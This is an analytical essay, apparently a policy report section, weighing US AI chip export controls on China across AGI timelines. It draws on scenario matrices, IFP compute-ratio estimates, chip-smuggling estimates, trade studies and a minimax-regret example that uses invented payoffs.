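- **Is it easy or hard to catch up after a breakthrough?** It is easy if a rival can steal the model, train an imitation on its outputs (distillation) or get similar results from older hardware. It is hard if frontier AI depends on things that are difficult to copy, such as chips, data, infrastructure and expertise.
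- **Is China racing to the frontier?** It might instead concentrate on using AI widely and imitating American advances.

Combining the answers gives eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman offer explicit advice on export controls in four of them.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten to the limit of enforceability, across the whole chip supply chain |
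| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | None |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Depends on why catching up is easy |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Useful for slowing China, if they don't hinder American deployment abroad |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | None |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Less benefit, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |
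| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | None |

When China is racing, the value of the controls depends more on how hard it is to catch up than on whether superintelligence is coming. If catching up is hard, Sullivan and Feldman want controls whether or not superintelligence is coming. If it is easy, they expect less from controls in both cases. Superintelligence mainly affects how much else the United States should give up for them.

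That is a problem for Brookings's conditional case for loosening the controls. Even without superintelligence, the United States could be in World Five, where the controls remain valuable. The case also requires catching up to be easy. Brookings's point that Chinese developers built highly capable models despite the controls is evidence about this second condition.

In World Three, chip controls are essentially useless if China has built a workable alternative to American chips and the systems around them. If China instead catches up through theft, distillation or the rapid spread of new algorithms, Sullivan and Feldman think the controls could still give the United States more time. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that even a stolen model needs chips to run, so a company with fewer chips can run fewer copies.

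The advice for World Seven is harder to understand. Sullivan and Feldman say China could get around the controls by quickly replicating American technology, which explains why the controls would bring little benefit but not how they could do harm. The harm would presumably occur in third countries. In Worlds Five and Seven, Sullivan and Feldman want American AI systems to spread abroad before Chinese ones do, and a Malaysian data centre that has to wait for an American licence may buy from Huawei instead. If that is what they mean, their warning about harm applies more to rules like the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and Indonesia than to refusing sales to China itself.

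They may have left out the controls in scenarios where China isn't racing because there would be less to hold back. That would be a mistake in World Two, where they expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence. China would have to start with the chips it already had, and a rule written that day would take at least a year to affect new Chinese models, given the lags estimated earlier. Policymakers who want controls to be working when China starts racing therefore have to adopt them while China still seems uninterested.

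It is also hard to tell from outside whether China is racing. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it isn't in a hurry, but they would also make sense if it were building its own chip industry for a longer race.

### Choosing a policy with the matrix

Sullivan and Feldman, who don't say which world is most likely, want policymakers to choose a base case, the world they think they are in, and check that each proposed policy makes sense there. The next step is to look at the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, and find ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes, even if those worlds seem unlikely. Policymakers should then hedge by adjusting the policy that suits the base case so that it also holds up in the dangerous worlds. To do that, they need to know which policies work in several worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do damage if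 the base case is wrong.

The essay also proposes that the National Security Council regularly test policies against the matrix and that the intelligence agencies track changes in the pace of AI progress, the speed of imitation and Chinese investment. The government would keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds.

If an official's base case is World Seven, open sales look reasonable because controls achieve little there. But in World One, the same policy would supply chips to a rival when even a narrow lead could be decisive. The official might hedge with capped sales, limiting the number of chips and continuing to block chipmaking equipment. A colleague whose base case is World One would start from full denial and try to reduce the harm in World Seven, perhaps by making licences easier to get for countries other than China, so their policies would differ less than their forecasts.

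The method doesn't tell the first official whether to set the cap at 100,000 chips or a million, though. Both count as hedging.

Sullivan's case for the controls used to be less conditional. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a summer 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that policy should treat powerful AI within a couple of years as a distinct possibility, but that he wasn't certain it would arrive even by 2030. The host, Nathan Labenz, thought the controls would limit Chinese AI in the short term, but he was much less sure they would if there was no AGI by 2030, because he could imagine China building a chip industry in five years.

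Sullivan answered that advanced chips help a country gain a military and intelligence advantage, so the United States shouldn't hand them to a competitor. He didn't address the point about timing. His argument applies in any world where withholding chips keeps the advantage from China. In the essay, about six months later, he accepts that in some worlds it doesn't. Since Sullivan helped make the policy, his admission that it could be useless or even harmful carries some weight.

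### RAND's sorting of policies by timeline

Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that are worth having on any AGI timeline from policies that make sense only on some.

Sarma and colleagues' examples of robust measures are technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. But officials who set strict near-term safety requirements are assuming a short timeline, while those who take a wait-and-see approach to the workforce are assuming a longer one. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly and plan to revisit them.

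The scenario matrices don't rate chip controls, and comparisons of national strategies are outside their scope. Their other advice is that security measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, while support for American competitiveness should continue whatever the forecast. Chip controls are a security measure that reduces American chip companies' sales, so these recommendations can conflict and don't settle which controls to choose.

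Sarma and colleagues also examine a common argument for acting early, that preparing too little for AGI does more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and the government wasn't ready, the results could include dangerous systems without safeguards, chaotic regulation and America losing its position to better-organized countries. If the government prepared early and transformative AI arrived only in 2050, the worst result would apparently be that it had built up staff and testing capacity sooner than necessary, and these would be useful anyway.

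The first objection to this argument is that the money and attention could have gone to something else. Premature rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, get in the way of open-source developers and hamper defensive uses of AI. Some research is never pursued, and that loss is impossible to count. People tend to underrate these drawbacks because they are spread out and slow to appear. The argument can also justify almost any precaution, since there is always some catastrophe that one more precaution might prevent. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should look for actions that are valuable in many scenarios. Where such actions exist, governments can take them without settling the dispute.

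The argument for early preparation is weaker for chip controls than for a testing laboratory. The worst outcome for the laboratory is roughly that the government paid for it too soon. But if AGI arrives in 2045, two decades of full denial could have left the United States worse off than if it had sold the chips. A few parts of the control system, such as staff who can trace where chips go, resemble the robust investments, but the value of refusing to sell chips depends more on when AGI arrives.

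Sarma and colleagues' advice to wait for evidence also suits chip controls poorly. They suggest reconsidering longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself. On the trend that METR measured in November, public models would reach a time horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, around May 2027. New equipment rules adopted then would not start to affect Chinese AI models until about 2032. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge more generally that on the shortest timelines there may be no time to watch and adjust.

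Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text. The researchers supplied outlines, checked the citations and revised the drafts, and they say they corrected invented references and outdated facts. They missed at least one inconsistency. The report defines "high-level machine intelligence" in one place as machines outperforming people at every task and in another as machines doing most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard. That is a reason to check the report's survey figures against the original papers. Such errors matter less for how the report sorts policies, which readers can judge for themselves.

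### Missing payoffs and dates

Neither work estimates how good or bad any policy would be in any scenario. Sullivan and Feldman say that controls would bring "less benefit" in World Seven and that the stakes in World One would be immense. To decide whether the protection controls offer in World One justifies their downsides in World Seven, an official needs some idea of the size of both. Sarma and colleagues look for strategies that do reasonably well across plausible futures, but don't say what counts as reasonable. Even thousands of computer-generated scenarios wouldn't solve this.

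Any numbers would be partly guesswork, which may be why neither work gives any. But an official who picks a cap has to make the same comparison anyway, and without numbers nobody else can see how they made it.

The eight worlds also have no dates, so the advice for World One is the same in 2028 as in 2040, although China might have few good chips of its own in 2028 and plenty in 2040. A long timeline doesn't correspond to any single world. Sullivan and Feldman define bounded AI as AI that hits limits at least for a while, so a future in which AGI arrives in 2040 could begin as World Five and turn into either World One or World Three, depending partly on how much of a chip industry China had built by then.

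The Ottawa exercise instead fixes the year at 2030 and varies how capable AI has become. This separates AGI by about 2030 from everything later, but it can't distinguish AGI arriving in 2033 from AGI arriving in 2045, and the case for chip controls may be quite different for those two dates.

Allowing only two answers per question is also a problem, especially for the question of how easy it is to catch up. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China had 15%. By the rough conversion used earlier, a five-to-one advantage is worth about 14 months. It isn't clear whether catching up counts as easy or hard for a rival 14 months behind. Sullivan and Feldman accept that each question could have a range of answers. But advocates expect tighter controls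 to increase the American lead from several months to a year or two, which falls in the middle of that range, where the matrix has no box.

### When the policy changes the scenario

A scenario matrix works best when the choice of policy doesn't affect which scenario occurs. A farmer choosing between two crops can list a wet summer and a dry one, because the crop doesn't change the weather. But chip controls affect how hard it is for China to catch up, as Sullivan and Feldman say. They add that China's decision to race will depend partly on how hard Beijing thinks catching up will be. So the controls may influence the answers to two of their three questions.

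The main purpose of chip controls is to make catching up harder, and an analysis that treats that difficulty as fixed leaves this out. Suppose, using invented figures, that catching up has a 70% chance of being hard under full denial and a 30% chance under open sales. An official who assumes 50% under either policy will count all the sales lost to denial but miss the 40-point increase in the chance that catching up is hard. The advice for World Seven has a related flaw, since the United States might be in World Seven because it sold the chips.

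People disagree about whether chip controls hinder or help China in catching up. Withholding chips makes catching up harder at first but may make it easier later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that Chinese efforts to replace American technology or design around it could make the controls less effective over the longer term. It also cites a January 2025 Brookings article, which argued that scarcity was leading Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently.

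Anthropic replies that developers have to run experiments to find more efficient methods, and these take a lot of computing power, so a country with more chips should find more of them. That seems right, but Chinese developers don't have to discover every improvement themselves if they can copy some.

China's spending shows some sign of a response to the controls. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, although overall chip investment dipped slightly. The controls may have caused part of that increase, but some of it could be stockpiling.

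The effect on China's willingness to race is even less certain. In the podcast interview, Labenz compared the chip controls to the oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan saw no evidence that Beijing had decided to go to war over chips. He also noted that people who make this comparison tend to say the controls don't work, and he found the two claims hard to reconcile. Both claims can be true, because a measure can alarm a government without stopping it. The controls could also affect the matrix without Beijing considering war, by leading it to spend more on frontier AI.

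Anthropic's *2028* paper avoids the problem by building the policy into the scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its controls, stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, speeds up its own use of AI, and holds a commanding lead. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls, and Chinese developers catch up or pull ahead. These scenarios connect the policy to its result, but both assume that transformative AI arrives by 2028, so they can't show how either policy would do if transformative AI came later. They also combine chip controls with other measures, so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from the chip controls.

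Anthropic treats an American lead as plainly good. Cass-Beggs and da Mota are less sure. They worry most about war if several countries or companies control superintelligent AI, and about global tyranny if only one does. Chip controls that worked perfectly could reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of tyranny. People will judge that outcome differently depending on how much they trust the leading country.

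A better matrix for chip controls would list only futures that the controls barely affect, and would count the controls' effect on China's ability to catch up as part of each policy's result. The futures could reasonably be defined by when AGI arrives, though the controls may shift that date slightly, for instance by changing how hard the United States and China race. The matrix would have a row for each policy and a column for each AGI date. Each box would need an estimate of how far China would trail the United States by that date under that policy, and what harm the policy would have done by then.

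## What is known about the effects of selling or withholding chips

Filling in such a matrix requires estimates of each policy's effects. Researchers have worked out in some detail how a year of chip sales would change the balance of compute between the United States and China. They know much less about how ten or twenty years of refusing to sell would affect Chinese chipmaking, and that effect matters most if AGI is far off.

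### How sales would shrink a 31-fold advantage

In October 2025, the US government was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of the company's flagship B300 at about half the price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated how those sales would affect the American compute advantage in 2026. IFP counted only chips produced that year and converted them to B300 equivalents by total processing performance.

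It expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that American customers would get three quarters of the American chips that didn't go to China, and customers in partner countries the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the ratio is:

(0.75 × 6,890,000) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

Any American chips that reach China add to the bottom of this fraction. Whether they also reduce the top depends on supply. If factories can make extra chips for Chinese buyers (elastic supply), American customers get as many as before. If factories are already at full capacity (inelastic supply), every chip for China is one fewer for everybody else. IFP worked out nine scenarios.

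| American chips that reach China in 2026 | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of planned American output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all American companies' planned output | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

(IFP describes the 1.6 scenario as sales of 31% of planned output, but the ratio only works out with 45%. The 31% is China's share once the extra chips count towards the total.)

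The ratio falls so quickly because China makes so few chips of its own. The first 167,000 B300 equivalents it buys, about 2.4% of American output, would cut the American advantage in half.

That also makes the advantage of 31 sensitive to forecasts of Chinese output. IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 and 160,000 B300 equivalents, and added 50% for other Chinese companies. The lower forecast alone would give an advantage of 56, and the higher one 22. If China buys chips in bulk, its own output hardly affects the advantage. For example, if it bought 45% of Nvidia's output and supply were elastic, the advantage would be 2.5 under the lower forecast and 2.4 under the higher one.

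The ratios with sales depend instead on how much China buys, which IFP had to estimate by analogy. The 26% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45% is based on the equipment industry, where Chinese buyers were stockpiling in 2024 and several suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. Neither figure accounts for Beijing refusing the chips. IFP considered that possibility but expected Chinese import restrictions to be brief or limited if Beijing cared about not falling further behind.

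The ratio also leaves out the chips each country already had. The American lead in those chips was about five to one in 2025, and one year at 31 to 1 would raise it but leave it far below 31 to 1. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or the United States count as American or partner compute, so the ratio overstates the advantage as long as renting is easy.

### The H200 estimates and the figure of 1.2

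Two months later, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the analysis for the H200 and estimated a 21- to 49-fold US advantage with no exports and no smuggling.

The range is wide because it depends on whether laboratories learn to train large models with 4-bit numbers. AI chips run faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, can use 4-bit numbers, while the H200 and Huawei's chips can't go below 8 bits. A B300 performs three times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, but at the time no leading laboratory was known to train large models in a way that used the extra speed. IFP assumed that about 70% of new American compute could use it. If laboratories learn how, that 70% becomes three times as fast, and total American compute rises by a factor of 2.4 (0.7 ×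 3 + 0.3). Multiplying 21 by 2.4 gives about 50, close to IFP's upper figure.

IFP's summary says unrestricted H200 sales would shrink the US advantage over China in new compute to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, and people have since quoted the 1.2 by itself. The body of the paper instead gives 4.0 to 1.3 if laboratories keep to 8-bit numbers and 6.7 to 2.1 if they use 4-bit ones. (One sentence attaches the 4-bit assumption to the wrong range, but the next makes the intended meaning clear.) The 1.2, which should probably be 1.3, is the worst result of several scenarios. It assumes very heavy Chinese buying and no American gain from 4-bit calculation. At the top of the summary's range, also with unrestricted sales, the United States has nearly seven times as much new compute as China.

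IFP assumed that Chinese buyers would spend the same amount on H200s as on B30As, getting 70% as much compute for their money, and that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies. It estimated that a training cluster of H200s as powerful as one made of B300s would cost about 50% more, or around five times as much if American laboratories manage to train with 4-bit numbers. At the 50% premium, selling only older chips makes Chinese compute more expensive but doesn't limit how much China can have, as a cap on the number of chips would.

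IFP's method can show what different limits would do. An H200 is worth about 0.26 of a B300 by total processing performance. Starting from the 31-fold advantage:

- Selling 100,000 H200s would reduce it to about 27.
- Selling a million would reduce it to about 12.

The first number is close to what Nvidia appears to have sold in 2026, and the second is close to what the January rule might have allowed. Licensed sales therefore changed the balance very little, and came to about a fortieth of the smallest B30A scenario with legal sales. But they were low because Beijing limited imports and Nvidia itself called a halt, so 2026 is a poor guide to how open sales would affect the balance if China wanted the chips.

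### How many chips smugglers move

A common estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The figure is the median result of a simulation that extrapolates from known cases, and the results range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

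The simulation draws random values for two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server makers and send some on to China. As a check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s (the H200's predecessor, with equal processing performance), though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

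IFP's smuggling scenarios use the same estimate. IFP converted 140,000 H100s to 37,000 B300 equivalents, which was 4% of American output in 2024, and assumed that smugglers would take the same 4% in 2026. Because output had grown more than sevenfold, this came to 276,000 B300 equivalents, enough to cut the American advantage from 31x to 11x. This result is as uncertain as the original estimate, which had a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000 chips. Under the same method, the low end gives an American advantage of about 25x and the high end gives one between 2x and 3x. On these numbers, uncertainty about smuggling matters nearly as much as the choice between full denial and open sales.

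Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has since narrowed the range. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that smugglers moved 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI compute. Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** A list of alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations adds up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the total, though the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The median was 530,000.
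- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely volume per dealer and added an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips themselves. The median was 700,000.

The second estimate takes much of its method and some of its inputs from Grunewald and Fist, so the agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks. Two cases also account for about nine tenths of the alleged diversions: an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of renting chips to Chinese firms. Epoch AI's medians still give some support to IFP's assumption of a constant share, since they come to roughly 4.5% of American output in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025.

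SemiAnalysis instead tracks where AI chips go after they leave the factory. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker models Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. IFP's power figures for servers suggest fewer chips, about 1.2 million if they were all H200s or 800,000 if they were all B300s. That is as much computing power as 1.2 to 2 million H100s, or less if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling.

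This is well above Epoch AI's median, but Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and much of the trade may have come later. In December, Nanos and colleagues pointed out that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending it. Part of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers. But the machines arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server, and prices jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at $11 billion or more for the year. They believe even more chips reach China by re-export from the United States.

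At IFP's price of $530,000 for a server with eight B300s, $11 billion would buy about 166,000 of the chips. Adding these and 100,000 licensed H200s to China's own output gives the US a roughly 14-fold advantage in chips acquired in 2026. This figure is very rough, and probably too high if re-exports are as large as SemiAnalysis believes. These estimates suggest that smugglers supplied several times as much compute as Nvidia's licensed sales.

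China also gets compute by renting chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimated in November that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, a formal policy of full denial could still leave China with a lot of compute, and its payoff depends heavily on enforcement.

### Whether Chinese companies innovate more when cut off

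In IFP's scenarios, China produces the same 167,000 B300 equivalents whether or not it can buy American chips. That is a fair assumption for 2026, because the equipment controls keep Huawei from making as many chips as it could sell, so removing Nvidia from the market can't raise Huawei's output. Over a decade, though, a shortage could lead Chinese companies to invest and invent more.

The best evidence on this comes from much older controls. In June 2007, BIS began requiring licences for certain goods with civilian and military uses when the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft list had covered 77 product codes, but BIS dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how two groups of Chinese companies changed after the rule: those that had imported goods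 from the final list before 2007, and those that had imported only the dropped goods. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the financial crisis, cancels out.

The controls reduced imports of the controlled goods by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from the world as a whole, relative to the comparison group, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The affected companies then spent 49.1% more on research and development and filed 41.3% more patent applications. Applications in the controlled technologies rose by 65.1%. The increase in patenting lasted until the data end in 2013.

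Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded most strongly in percentage terms. Their related patent applications rose 361%, but that was an increase of only about 0.07 applications per supplier per year, from a base of roughly 0.02. Liu and colleagues also inferred who supplied whom from 2014 invoices. This leaves out suppliers that had gone out of business by then and may include some that started selling to these companies later.

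When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a very similar unaffected one, the increases in patenting and inventors remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. Another method, which needed a smaller sample, gave estimates that were similar in size but less certain.

This partly supports the premise that controls speed up China's replacement of foreign technology. Patents and research budgets measure effort, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether that effort led to lasting gains in technology or productivity. The affected companies' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. AI chips are also much harder to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list, because making them depends on imported equipment.

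It matters whether China can get chipmaking equipment from countries other than the United States. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, covers monthly trade in chips and chipmaking equipment from January 2017 to August 2024, a period that included four rounds of American controls. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21% but had no clear effect on American equipment exports. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

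The equipment controls may have worked better than those numbers suggest. The product codes don't separate the most advanced machines from older ones, and ASML could never ship its EUV machines to China. Some of the extra orders were probably for older types of chip, and others may have been stockpiling before the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls in 2023. The study does show that an American ban on equipment can send orders to allies unless they join it. Estimating the payoff of full denial or capped sales therefore requires an assumption about Dutch and Japanese policy.

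### What the controls cost each country

Export controls can slow technological progress in the country that imposes them as well as in its rival. *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) models both effects across 17 large economies, the rest of the world and 23 sectors. In the model, countries learn from what they import, so withholding goods from China slows its progress. But companies also do more research when they have a bigger market, so American companies do less when they lose customers in China. Chinese companies may do more because they face less foreign competition.

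The model's central parameter is the elasticity of learning with respect to trade, which Ma and colleagues estimated at about 0.31 from patent citations between 1996 and 2019. At that value, if a source's share of a country's purchases halves, the knowledge flowing from that source to the country falls by about 19% (1 − 0.5^0.31).

They then modeled the export controls as an American tax of either 30% or 100% on exports to China in six sectors with military uses. The results below are for the sector that includes chips and for each economy as a whole.

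| Change from no export controls | 30% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese computer and electronics technology | −2.2% | −4.6% |
| Chinese computer and electronics research | −1.2% | −2.5% |
| American computer and electronics technology | −0.1% | +0.3% |
| American computer and electronics research | −1.1% | −1.0% |
| Chinese real income | −0.39% | −0.82% |
| American real income | −0.06% | −0.05% |

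In a revised version, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) again found that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

Ma and colleagues emphasize that Chinese research rises in most of the targeted sectors, but in the model it falls in computers and electronics. Liu and colleagues found the opposite after 2007. Their study covered particular companies and goods, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other, but neither settles what happens in AI chips. The model's technology index also exaggerates the change in productivity. By the model's formula, a 4.6% fall in the index means productivity in the sector is only about 0.9% lower.

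Ma and colleagues also guessed the size of the tax. Bonnet and colleagues calculated that the actual controls reduced American chip exports by as much as a 4% to 7% tax would have. That figure is an average over all kinds of chips, most of which the United States still allows China to buy. For the best AI chips, the equivalent tax would be enormous. Ma and colleagues' rates fall between that average and the equivalent tax on the best chips, so they don't describe either very well.

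The table probably understates American losses. The model counts revenue from an export tax as American income, but refusing a licence brings in no revenue. The 25% charge on H200s is closer to the model than full denial is.

Studies of individual American companies find more noticeable costs. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, examines the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies became less likely to sell the targeted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Such costs may now fall on more of the economy, since the share of American exports under some form of control doubled between 2010 and 2024. A New York Fed study by Crosignani, Silva and colleagues found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost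 $130 billion in market value, and that their profitability, employment and bank lending fell.

Nvidia loses little revenue by withholding a chip from China while buyers elsewhere want more AI chips than factories can make, because the chip goes to another customer. In IFP's terms, supply is inelastic, which also makes selling to China worse for the American compute advantage. If supply catches up with demand, Nvidia loses the full profit on each chip it can't sell to China. The commercial argument for selling should therefore get stronger if the AI boom slows down, which is more likely on a long timeline.

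### From compute to strategic value

IFP lists three benefits a larger compute advantage would bring the United States: better models, more AI companies at the frontier and more capacity to run AI systems. It doesn't say how large any of these benefits would be, or whether a 31-fold advantage is much better than a 12-fold one. The rough conversion used earlier equates a 31-fold advantage with a lead of about 30 months, a 12-fold advantage with 21 months and a 2.4-fold advantage with 8 months.

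Those leads are probably overestimates, because Chinese developers can copy American methods and concentrate their chips in a few laboratories. The ratio is a better guide to how much AI each country can run, so it should matter more to an official who worries about mass use of AI by an army or an intelligence service than to one who worries about which country trains the first AGI.

The value of selling or withholding chips also depends on what the government wants. Ma and colleagues used their model to find the best American trade taxes on China under two goals. If the United States cares only about its own income, the best policy in the model is to subsidize exports to China in sectors such as information technology, because the larger market pays for more American research. This raises American income by 3.95% and China's by 6.49%. If the United States also wants China to be poorer, the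 best policy is to tax those exports so heavily that trade stops, which raises American income by 1.43% and lowers China's by 1.05%. Both results come from the same model and differ only because the goals differ, so better data would not remove the disagreement.

Better data would help show how Chinese investment responds to US chip sales, since IFP's scenarios hold that investment fixed. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the response matters for timelines. Suppose Chinese output starts at 167,000 B300 equivalents in 2026 and grows by 40% a year if the United States sells China another 300,000 every year from 2027. If withholding those chips raises Chinese growth to 50%, then by 2033, in the middle of the medium band, China will have acquired more chips in total than it would have with the American sales. If withholding raises growth only to 42%, that doesn't happen until 2038,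 well into the long band. None of these studies estimates the effect on growth precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

Economists could build a model that traces the effects of a chip restriction through cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese chipmakers, as they do for a tariff on steel, but the data they need may not exist. They would have to know which Chinese companies rent which chips and from whom, how readily buyers switch between Nvidia and Huawei, and how many chips are smuggled. Very little of this is public. BIS will probably learn more about the rentals from the licence applications that data-centre operators must submit by February 2027, but it may not publish the information.

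## Minimax regret applied to chip controls

An official who has scored every policy under every timeline still needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule weights each timeline by its probability, which brings back the dispute over forecasts. Minimax regret needs no probabilities. It compares each policy with the best policy for each timeline and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

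Britain's electricity system operator uses minimax regret every year when it recommends how much generating capacity to buy (Anderson and Zachary, 2022, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*). Anderson and Zachary think public bodies like the rule because it is cautious and because nobody can accuse these bodies of choosing probabilities that favour a particular firm. For chip controls, the rule gives a definite answer on one plausible set of payoffs, but small changes to the payoffs or to the list of policies reverse that answer.

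### The rule and its rivals

Write u(a, s) for the payoff of policy a if timeline s comes true. The regret of policy a in that timeline is

r(a, s) = [max over b of u(b, s)] − u(a, s)

where b runs over every available policy. A policy that turns out to be the best one has zero regret. Minimax regret takes each policy's largest regret across the timelines and picks the policy for which that number is smallest.

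The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a variation on Abraham Wald's maximin rule. Under maximin, the official picks the policy whose worst payoff is highest. Savage called this "ultra-pessimistic" in a passage Manski quotes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates the problem with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it brings a loss of 1 whatever its condition, while using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and a loss of 10 if it isn't. Under maximin, the owner reasonably replaces the ladder, but would still replace it however many free tests suggested it was sound, because the tests could be wrong. Minimax regret also counts throwing away a good ladder as a mistake, so the tests can change the decision. In Manski's medical version, a doctor following maximin keeps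 using the old treatment whatever a trial of the new one shows, while following minimax regret is close to choosing whichever treatment did better.

The third rule is expected value, which multiplies each payoff by the probability of its timeline and adds up the results. Savage came to prefer it. The preface to the 1972 edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

### An invented payoff table

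The payoffs below are for the US government, and higher is better. All the numbers are invented for illustration, because studies of chip sales don't come close to establishing real ones.

| Invented payoffs | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial | 80 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Capped sales | 50 | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| Open sales | 20 | 35 | 65 | 20 |

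The payoffs follow the common argument about timelines, so full denial does best if AGI comes soon and open sales do best if it comes late. Each regret is the highest payoff in the column minus the policy's own payoff.

| Regrets from the invented payoffs | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Capped sales | 30 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
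| Open sales | 60 | 35 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret picks full denial, and maximin picks capped sales.

This table gives a good reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin. Suppose long timelines were 20 points better under every policy, perhaps because people would have more time to make AI safe. The differences between policies would stay the same, and so would the regrets. But the worst payoff of full denial would rise to 60 while that of capped sales stayed at 50, so maximin would switch to full denial. The choice of chip controls shouldn't depend on benefits that the controls don't affect.

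### Break-even probabilities

An official who is willing to use probabilities can work out where the choice between full denial and capped sales changes. Full denial is 30 points better on a short timeline, 5 points better on a medium one and 20 points worse on a long one. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, it has the higher expected payoff when

P(short) > 0.4 − 0.5 × P(medium)

The break-even chance of a short timeline is 25% if a medium timeline has a 30% chance, and 40% if a medium timeline has no chance. On these payoffs, anyone who thinks a short timeline is more than 40% likely should therefore prefer full denial, regardless of how likely they think medium and long timelines are. Open sales has the highest expected payoff only if the chance of a long timeline is above 86%.

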